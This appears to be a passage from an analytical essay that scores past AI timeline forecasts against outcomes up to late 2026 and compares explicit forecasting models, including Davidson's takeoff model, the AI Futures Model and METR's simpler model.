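The auditor estimated that unhobbling added 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, but admitted that the conversion from benchmark gains to compute was not rigorous. Updating the estimate would count some of Epoch AI's algorithmic progress twice. Aschenbrenner also expected unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that can work on a project for weeks, which is easier to check. In October 2025 Karpathy was still calling agents "slop". Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he described them as a powerful alien tool that was shaking his profession. For programming, at least, the change came well before the end of 2027.

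Aschenbrenner also made predictions about money and hardware. The table gives the most recent figure for each from the audit or from Wiblin.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company earns AI revenue of $10 billion a year | early 2025 | Microsoft reached $13 billion in January 2025 |
| The largest cluster equals 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips | mid-2025 (the auditor's interpolation) | 100,000 to 150,000 |
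| A company earns AI revenue of $100 billion a year | mid-2026 | Anthropic was at $47 billion in May 2026 |
| The world invests $500 billion a year in AI | 2026 | about $600 billion |

Aschenbrenner expected revenue to double every six months, so Anthropic, at $47 billion, is about half a year behind his forecast. In July, Wiblin expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to pass $200 billion a year by the end of 2026.

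### Did abilities and work follow?

Aschenbrenner predicted another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about two jumps. On the ECI, AI had advanced nearly two jumps by November 2026, more than a year before his deadline. The index doesn't go back to GPT-2, so this comparison assumes that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He expected this to be enough for AI to do an expert's job. On individual tasks, it often is. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. (The later graders were AI systems, which may be more generous than people.)

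Models do worse at whole jobs. In AA-Briefcase, a newer test, models must do a month of work in fields such as product management, starting from thousands of disorganized files. Fable 5 leads, but it met every requirement on only about 3% of the tasks. The company Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and set up electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and after two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that no model met the employee standard on any of Epoch's own tasks.

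A 50% time horizon can hide this problem. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at the edge of its ability, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. An employer who wanted to replace a whole team would still need people for the tasks it never completes.

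Aschenbrenner's most specific forecast was that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The engineering part is close to being met. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Research is harder to judge. Anthropic had AI systems compare Claude Mythos's suggestions with the directions its researchers had taken. They judged Mythos's suggestion better in 64% of cases where the researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

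### Sanders's test

In 2023 Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI and expected transformative AI to take a long time, proposed a way to settle a disagreement with a commenter who thought GPT-4 was close to automating remote workers. The commenter would get a point if GPT-5 or GPT-6 automated most remote work, and Sanders would get one if it took until GPT-8 or later. It would be a tie if GPT models first became tools that transformed jobs and GPT-7 then automated them.

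By OpenAI's names, the commenter has all but lost. GPT-6.2 is out, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index in July was 15.8%. But in 2023 a whole number still suggested 100 times more compute and a large gain in ability. Depending on which of these we keep, today's best models have different numbers:

| What the number measures | Today's frontier |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's names | GPT-6.2 |
| Ability (ECI) | GPT-5.8 to GPT-6 |
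| Effective compute, assuming steady growth | GPT-5.3 |
| Raw compute of the largest known run | GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.9 |

Measured by raw compute, no model has yet made even the jump to GPT-5, so the commenter's forecast could still come true. Some of the most surprising models have no GPT number. The newsletter post *GPT-5* names o1 and o3 as the models that shocked people after GPT-4.

The change in naming also shifts the dates on Sanders's side of the test. In 2023, a forecaster who allowed 2.8 years per version would have expected GPT-8 in 2034 and GPT-10 in 2040. OpenAI took only 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and at that pace GPT-8 would arrive in late 2028 and GPT-10 in early 2031. If GPT-8 then automated most remote work, Sanders would win his own test, even though most people would say that such an early date supported short timelines.

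Sanders made other predictions that don't depend on names. He wrote that by 2030 no AI would be able to do all of his 2023 job or get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it, and that there would be no AI managers or AI retail workers. The Stockholm café arguably has an AI manager already, although it performs badly, so the prediction about managers is much harder to judge than the one about the Prius.

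### The 2023 dialogue

In the dialogue that Habryka, Cotra and colleagues recorded in November 2023, the median forecasts for remote jobs were 4 years for Kokotajlo (late 2027), 13 for Cotra (late 2036) and 40 for Erdil (2063).

Cotra relied most openly on successive GPT models. She said four OOMs of extra training compute seemed about right for an AI engineer that works at ten times human speed, and that this meant "less than GPT-6". GPT-6 has been released and OpenAI has no such engineer, so her forecast was wrong about GPT-6. But nobody has tested her compute estimate, because four OOMs beyond GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. She also expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. Grok 4's cost half a billion, though her forecast runs until late 2027.

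Kokotajlo also reasoned from bigger models, sketching a scenario in which two successors to GPT-4, a year apart, each brought new abilities as GPT-4 had. He didn't present this scenario as his median forecast. He said he could easily imagine transformative AI by 2025, and that he had doubled his estimate of the time remaining because things usually take longer than he expects.

| Stage | Scenario date | What happened |
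| --- | --- | --- |
| A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | early 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI released such models between October 2024 and January 2025 |
| Many people leave an agent to work on its own | mid-2024 | around December 2025, mainly for programming |
| An even bigger model plays some new games well at once | early 2025 | GPT-4.5 was bigger, but the games are hard to score |
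| Agents write much of the code at AI companies, and researchers seem twice as productive | mid-2025 | roughly mid-2026, at Anthropic |
| AI does nearly all the research at an AI company | early 2026 | not by December 2026 |
| Superintelligence | mid-2026 | not by December 2026 |

The stages that have happened came roughly 8 to 16 months late, and the delays did not consistently grow from the early stages to the later ones. Erdil thought forecasters should allow for surprises by multiplying the wait. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years, because he thought people underestimate how long a plan takes but don't make the same mistake when they extend a trend. So far the delays look more like an addition than a multiplication, but the evidence is thin because, as Erdil rightly said, the stages were too vague to score easily.

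In Erdil's own median scenario, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and single AI companies earned perhaps $30 billion a year after ten. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025, after 20 months, and Anthropic passed $30 billion in annualized revenue within two and a half years. Erdil also expected training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP in that scenario, but the largest known run used a twentieth of the low end. AI therefore became valuable much sooner than he expected, and apparently with less compute. Nothing has yet refuted his main claim that AI would be valuable without transforming the economy.

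Cotra's expectations were wrong in both directions. Commenting on Habryka and colleagues' dialogue about a year later, she said she had expected a new set of agent benchmarks to last two to three years, but models were on course to master them in 1 to 1.5. On the benchmarks alone, she would seem too cautious. But she still had no agent that could reliably book her a flight, which she had expected before agents could do hour-long programming tasks.

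All three have since moved:

| Forecaster | 2023 median for 99% of remote jobs | More recent median | What the recent median is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | late 2027 | mid-2028 | an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI ones |
| Cotra | late 2036 | early 2030 | AI companies would sooner lose all their human researchers than go back to 2020-era AI |
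| Erdil | 2063 | 2040 | full automation |

Kokotajlo's date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought it forward from late 2029. The group's dates have since moved slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His new target covers only software engineering, so his date for 99% of remote jobs has probably slipped by more than the table shows. Cotra's new target is also narrower than her old one. But Greenblatt reports that her median for a much broader target, which includes factories and other physical industry, is mid-2032, still more than four years before her old date for remote jobs.

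Erdil's forecast has changed the most. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that models based on compute captured most of what mattered, in which case he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. His long timelines came from the possibility that they didn't. By 2025, on the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he expected transformative AI in 2045 or later. His median of 2040 comes from a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. The three medians were 36 years apart in 2023 and are now about 12 years apart, although they no longer refer to the same event.

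### Why Greenblatt changed his mind twice

At the start of 2025 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered these figures to about 15% and 45%.

He had thought progress might be very fast in 2025, with perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. Developers greatly scaled up RL, and he believed several training runs, including GPT-5's, were much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed. Horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he suspected that part of the improvement was a one-time gain from o3.

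Greenblatt arrived at the lower probability by estimating how long each step would take. He thought AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and that automating research engineering would then take about two more years. Full automation of AI research might take another three to 18 months. To finish by the start of 2029, AI would probably have to reach the first milestone by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it could complete to double every 96 days. He expected each doubling to take 170 days, which would put that milestone about four years away, and gave the faster pace a 25% chance.

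GPT-5's release prompted this update, but Greenblatt told a reader on the Redwood Research blog (2025) that most of it came from the rest of the year. The reader had suggested that OpenAI was aiming for a small, cheap model. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used only 1.7 to 8 times GPT-4's compute, which supports that suggestion. Greenblatt may therefore have treated a modest scale-up as a large one with disappointing results.

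In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability for the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. (SWE stands for software engineering.) Several models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute in 2026. He had also underestimated how well AI would do on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's, and now thought it was about 20 times longer.

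In his own experiments, he gave the agents two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. An agent can correct its mistakes when it can run a test after every change, but those tests don't reveal a poor choice of experiment.

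Greenblatt's forecast for full automation rose from 15% in August to perhaps 26%, slightly less than the near-doubling suggests. He defines full automation as the point where losing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. The footnote that gives the 26% figure also gives 30% for AI research parity, the milestone in Cotra's row of the table above, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with the August figure.

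Faster growth in time horizons doesn't fully explain the two-year shift in Greenblatt's median for full automation either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that, if time horizons doubled every 125 days, AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had expected in August. Greenblatt replied that he also expected faster progress and more acceleration from AI itself.

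Greenblatt's assumption that time horizons were two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's now looks doubtful. Naam later put the gap at more than 30-fold for both OpenAI and Google. If that is right, AI's performance on METR's tasks is weaker evidence about the automation of AI research than Greenblatt assumed.

### How much can these forecasts show?

Several of the forecasts aren't due yet. Aschenbrenner's deadline and Kokotajlo's original median both fall at the end of 2027, and Greenblatt's probability is for the end of 2028. Even then, a single outcome may be only weak evidence of who was right.

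In the dialogue, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) by 2027, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. Suppose an observer had trusted all three equally. The observer could then update that trust by the probability each had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Trust in Kokotajlo | Trust in Cotra | Trust in Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
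| It arrives by 2027 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| It doesn't | 22% | 36% | 42% |

Erdil's view loses most of its support if transformative AI arrives by the forecast date, but Kokotajlo's loses only a third if it doesn't, because he gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't. Forecasters with short timelines can therefore miss a date without being badly wrong, and it takes several misses to discredit them.

The forecasts are also not independent. Cotra wrote in her comment on the dialogue that she now defers heavily to Greenblatt and others like him, and nearly all of these forecasters watch METR's time horizons. When the same few models disappoint or impress all of them, their dates move together. Wiblin spent the end of 2025 preparing a video on why timelines had lengthened, but by the time he released it, opinion had already shifted back toward shorter timelines. In July he moved his own dates about a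 year earlier.

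## Do more explicit forecasting models avoid these faults?

Some forecasters use a set of equations instead of counting jumps. Examples include Tom Davidson's takeoff model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025 and a simpler model that METR published in February 2026. In all three, AI can do more of the work of AI research as effective compute grows. This speeds up research, which makes software more efficient and so adds to effective compute. The pace of progress can therefore change as the calculation runs, whereas a forecaster who multiplies the number of jumps by a fixed interval has to choose that interval at the start.

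### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, kept Cotra's idea of a compute requirement based on the human brain. He added a gradual path toward it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that launched the AI Futures Model, outlines his calculation:

1. Split AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks.
2. Choose the effective compute at which AI can do 20% of those tasks and the higher level at which it can do all of them.
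3. Combine the share of tasks AI can do with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. This gives the total research effort.
4. Convert research effort into more efficient software, with a formula from growth economics in which each further gain is harder to find.
5. Multiply software efficiency by training compute to get the new effective compute, and repeat.

The gap in step 2 largely determines how gradual the change is. If the gap is 4 OOMs and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, AI goes from automating a fifth of research tasks to automating all of them in four years, or sooner once automation speeds up research. A gap of 8 OOMs would double that time.

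With its original settings, Davidson's model forecast artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. So even a model with a detailed account of automation depends on assumed growth rates, as a plain count does, and correcting them moves its forecast about a decade earlier. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034.

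### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, took its requirement from benchmarks instead of the brain. Its first target is an Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version works as follows:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and extends METR's trend until AI reaches it. This gives the effective compute required.
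2. An S-curve gives the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. It matches an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reaches 100% at the requirement.
3. Automation adds coding labor, with diminishing returns. A hundred times more labor counts as coding about ten times faster.
4. Coding labor and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Neither can fully replace the other.
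5. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. A researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one.
6. The result raises software efficiency, and the loop starts again.

Later milestones depend mainly on research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and makes all of them unnecessary. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

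Step 1 contains two guesses that can move the date by years. One is the required horizon. Kokotajlo initially chose three years of human work (at an 80% success rate), while Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, chose about 125 years. Lifland's figure is about 42 times Kokotajlo's, a difference of slightly more than one jump if a jump lengthens horizons 36-fold. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo later cut his figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

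The other guess is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. Suppose the horizon has to double 14 times and the first doubling takes five months:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 14 doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 10% shorter | 3.2 years |
| the same | 5.8 years |
| 10% longer | 11.7 years |

In the first row, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 50 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland favor this kind of curve because they expect AI eventually to beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite at a finite date. But the past trend gives little information about how strongly the curve will bend. When Kokotajlo made every doubling equally hard and kept his other inputs the same, his date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. METR found that changing this parameter could move the date from 2028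 to 2049.

By August 2026 the group had added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or about 46-fold per 25-point jump. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The dates have moved a long way in a year:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
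| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives in October 2070 or later. The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and covers a harder milestone than the earlier ones. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

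### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and depended too much on time horizons. It has 33 parameters. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two equations. The first gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *f*:

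*f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v*

*C* is compute and *S* is software efficiency, so *C × S* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* controls how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The left side is the odds, so this is the S-curve on which equal jumps multiply the odds by the same factor.

The second equation gives the yearly increase in software efficiency:

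*increase in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)*

*L* is human labor. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so fast that they never cause delay, and that people move to the rest. Automation feeds back into the speed of research by putting more people on each remaining task. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. At 90% it gets ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many.

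The exponents *α* and *ζ* say how much extra labor and extra compute help, and *β* says how quickly new gains get harder to find. Kwa calls his values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of AI research tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
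| Slowness of automation (1/*v*) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains (*β*) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to labor and compute together (*α + ζ*) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labor's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labor | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly, falling from 2 times a year in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

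A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and runs the equations forward. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks by 2032 (METR gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 in its conclusions). Kwa made the cautious assumption that this share never reaches 100%.

The feedback is weaker than it sounds. With the exponents at the middle of their ranges, a hundred times more labor on each task raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Once software is ten times more efficient, developers need about 4.5 times as much research to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. In the simulations, efficiency rises enormously, but its percentage growth slows despite the automation.

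### How far one parameter moves METR's date

The two inputs that matter most are how hard it is to make further software gains and how slowly automation proceeds. METR's staff disagree about the second input, and Kwa's colleague David Rein would raise the low end of its range from 1.5 to 2.1.

The next table shows how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 37.5% of research tasks, the middle of Kwa's range, to doing 99%. The last column divides that increase by the growth rate in Kwa's inputs for January 2026, about 1.1 OOMs a year, which gives a plain count like Barnett's that ignores the feedback.

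| Slowness (1/*v*) | Distance to 99% | Jumps of 3 OOMs | Date by plain division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3.3 OOMs | 1.1 | end of 2028 |
| 2.1 | 4.7 OOMs | 1.6 | early 2030 |
| 2.85 (middle) | 6.3 OOMs | 2.1 | late 2031 |
| 3.6 | 8.0 OOMs | 2.7 | early 2033 |
| 4.2 | 9.3 OOMs | 3.1 | mid-2034 |

In the middle row, plain division comes within about a year of METR's median. The gap widens as the wait gets longer. At a slowness of 3.6, METR's full calculation gives about 2036, three years later than the table, because it includes a slowdown in compute and staff growth after 2029 that a plain count at today's pace leaves out. METR also reports that raising *β* to 0.9 moves the date to 2034.

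Labor's share of the returns hardly affects the date, although economists might expect it to be crucial. Labor and compute both grow quickly in the model, so it makes little difference which one research depends on more.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. That is a strong claim to base on variations of the AI Futures Model, since they share most of its structure. Kwa also thinks the model probably can't be tested on years before 2026, because it is mainly about automation and there was very little of it before 2025.

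### Which faults remain?

| | Plain count | Davidson's model | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What replaces the jump | | OOMs of effective compute | a doubling of the time horizon or growth in coding uplift or revenue, converted to effective compute | OOMs of effective compute |
| How ability becomes task coverage | the forecaster's judgment | a chosen gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | an S-curve for coding, then a scale of research taste | an S-curve that never reaches 100% |
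| Can the pace change? | only if the forecaster picks a new interval | yes | yes | yes |
| How gains from several methods combine | by an exchange rate, if at all | one software-efficiency term | one software-efficiency term | one software-efficiency term |
| Target | varies | artificial general intelligence | Automated Coder and later milestones | 99% of AI research tasks |
| Latest date | varies | late 2020s or early 2030s | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | mid- to late 2032 |

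The models remove two faults. They measure progress in effective compute throughout, so a forecaster can't count jumps of one size and time them by another. They also allow the interval between jumps to vary.

More explicit models still assume that equal jumps bring equal progress, but they build the assumption into a curve. The August version of the AI Futures Model treats the ECI as a linear function of OOMs of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, whether the best model scores 126 or 174. In METR's model, one 3-OOM jump multiplies the odds of automation by between 5 and 100, depending on *v*. Starting from 37.5% of research tasks, the next jump could bring AI to between 76% and 98%. Someone who says "two more jumps" is also guessing how much each jump adds, but leaves the guess unstated.

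These models still add up different methods, but now within the software-efficiency term. Pretraining algorithms, RL and better data all raise the same number, so a one-off gain looks like lasting growth. Suppose half of the OOMs in Kwa's fivefold yearly improvement came from the first stage of RL, which took little compute, and won't recur. Software efficiency would then grow 2.2-fold a year, and plain division in the middle row above would give early 2034 instead of late 2031. The AI Futures Project concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

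Multiplying compute by software efficiency also treats the two as independent, although some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the error is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he guesses that they do. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

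### The November surprise

The AI Futures Model failed an early test. METR's November estimates imply that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This is a fragile way to forecast. The simulations that survive come from one edge of the original distribution, and the mismatch itself suggests that something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler methods:

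| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to the November speedup | February 2027 |

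The full model gives the earliest date partly because it adds further acceleration from automation. Its date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 1.7 figure itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

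Tadepalli also objects that the AI Futures Model treats its last step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at everything, as one more research milestone. People who expect transformative AI to take a long time usually think progress will slow at this step, because AI companies lack data from other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report is not evidence against this view.

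In *AI Takeoff*, LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapts the November model to estimate how much such a bottleneck might matter. The adapted model divides research taste into two parts: predicting which small experiments will still work at large scale, which a developer can check, and judging whether a better score brings any real benefit, which is much harder to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the hard-to-check part improves by only 0.5, the date is 20 months later, in February 2029. There is little data for estimating that part's rate of improvement.

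Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects any forecast of an accelerating process to be this sensitive. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and recommends planning for both cases.

### Is the complexity worth it?

Kwa says that a complex model can be more accurate than a simple one but can also fit the past too closely, react strongly to small changes in its assumptions and be hard to understand. A commenter on the launch post found the number of parameters overwhelming, couldn't find all the equations in one place and said that using the model meant trusting whoever had estimated the parameters.

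The group's earlier model shows how such detail can hide errors. It accompanied *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, and its forecast date for superhuman coding was about five years earlier than the December model's. Roughly two of those five years came from overestimating how much AI would speed up research before it could code at a superhuman level. The overestimate came partly from a bug and partly from the group assuming, without noticing, that software gains never get harder to find.

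The AI Futures Model states that only some of its values rest on data, that the rest are intuitive guesses, and that nobody should trust it completely. It argues that forecasters weigh many considerations anyway, and that a model lets others inspect them. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, replied to a commenter that a few parameters matter far more than the others, and that users can switch some features off. Eli Lifland has defended detail on similar grounds when discussing the *AI 2027* scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even if each one is unlikely.

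The defense has some force, because the authors found the hidden assumption by examining equations. Nobody could find an equivalent mistake in a feeling that AI needs two more jumps. The authors also override the model when they distrust it. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about.

A forecaster can get much of the benefit with far fewer inputs. The August update includes a calculation with only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the excess over normal speed (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, about six months later than his full forecast.

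Using the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April would bring the date forward to September 2027, while using 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, would delay it until spring 2030. The forecast depends heavily on a quantity nobody has measured well, which is easier to see in this calculation than in a model with 33 parameters.

The three methods in the August update gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took that as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

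Counting jumps can also test a complex model's output. Lifland and colleagues published their model's February 2027 date about three months ahead of it. Between June and November, the best ECI score rose at about 28 points a year, which would add 7 points in three months, less than a third of a jump. Yet in November, no model Epoch AI tested met Epoch's employee standard on any of its tasks. To believe the February date, a forecaster has to think that a third of a jump is enough to replace every human researcher, that unreleased models are already far ahead of public ones, or that the pace is about to rise sharply. The same pace would add 1.3 jumps by the end of 2027, which makes Lifland and colleagues' own forecast easier to believe than their model's.
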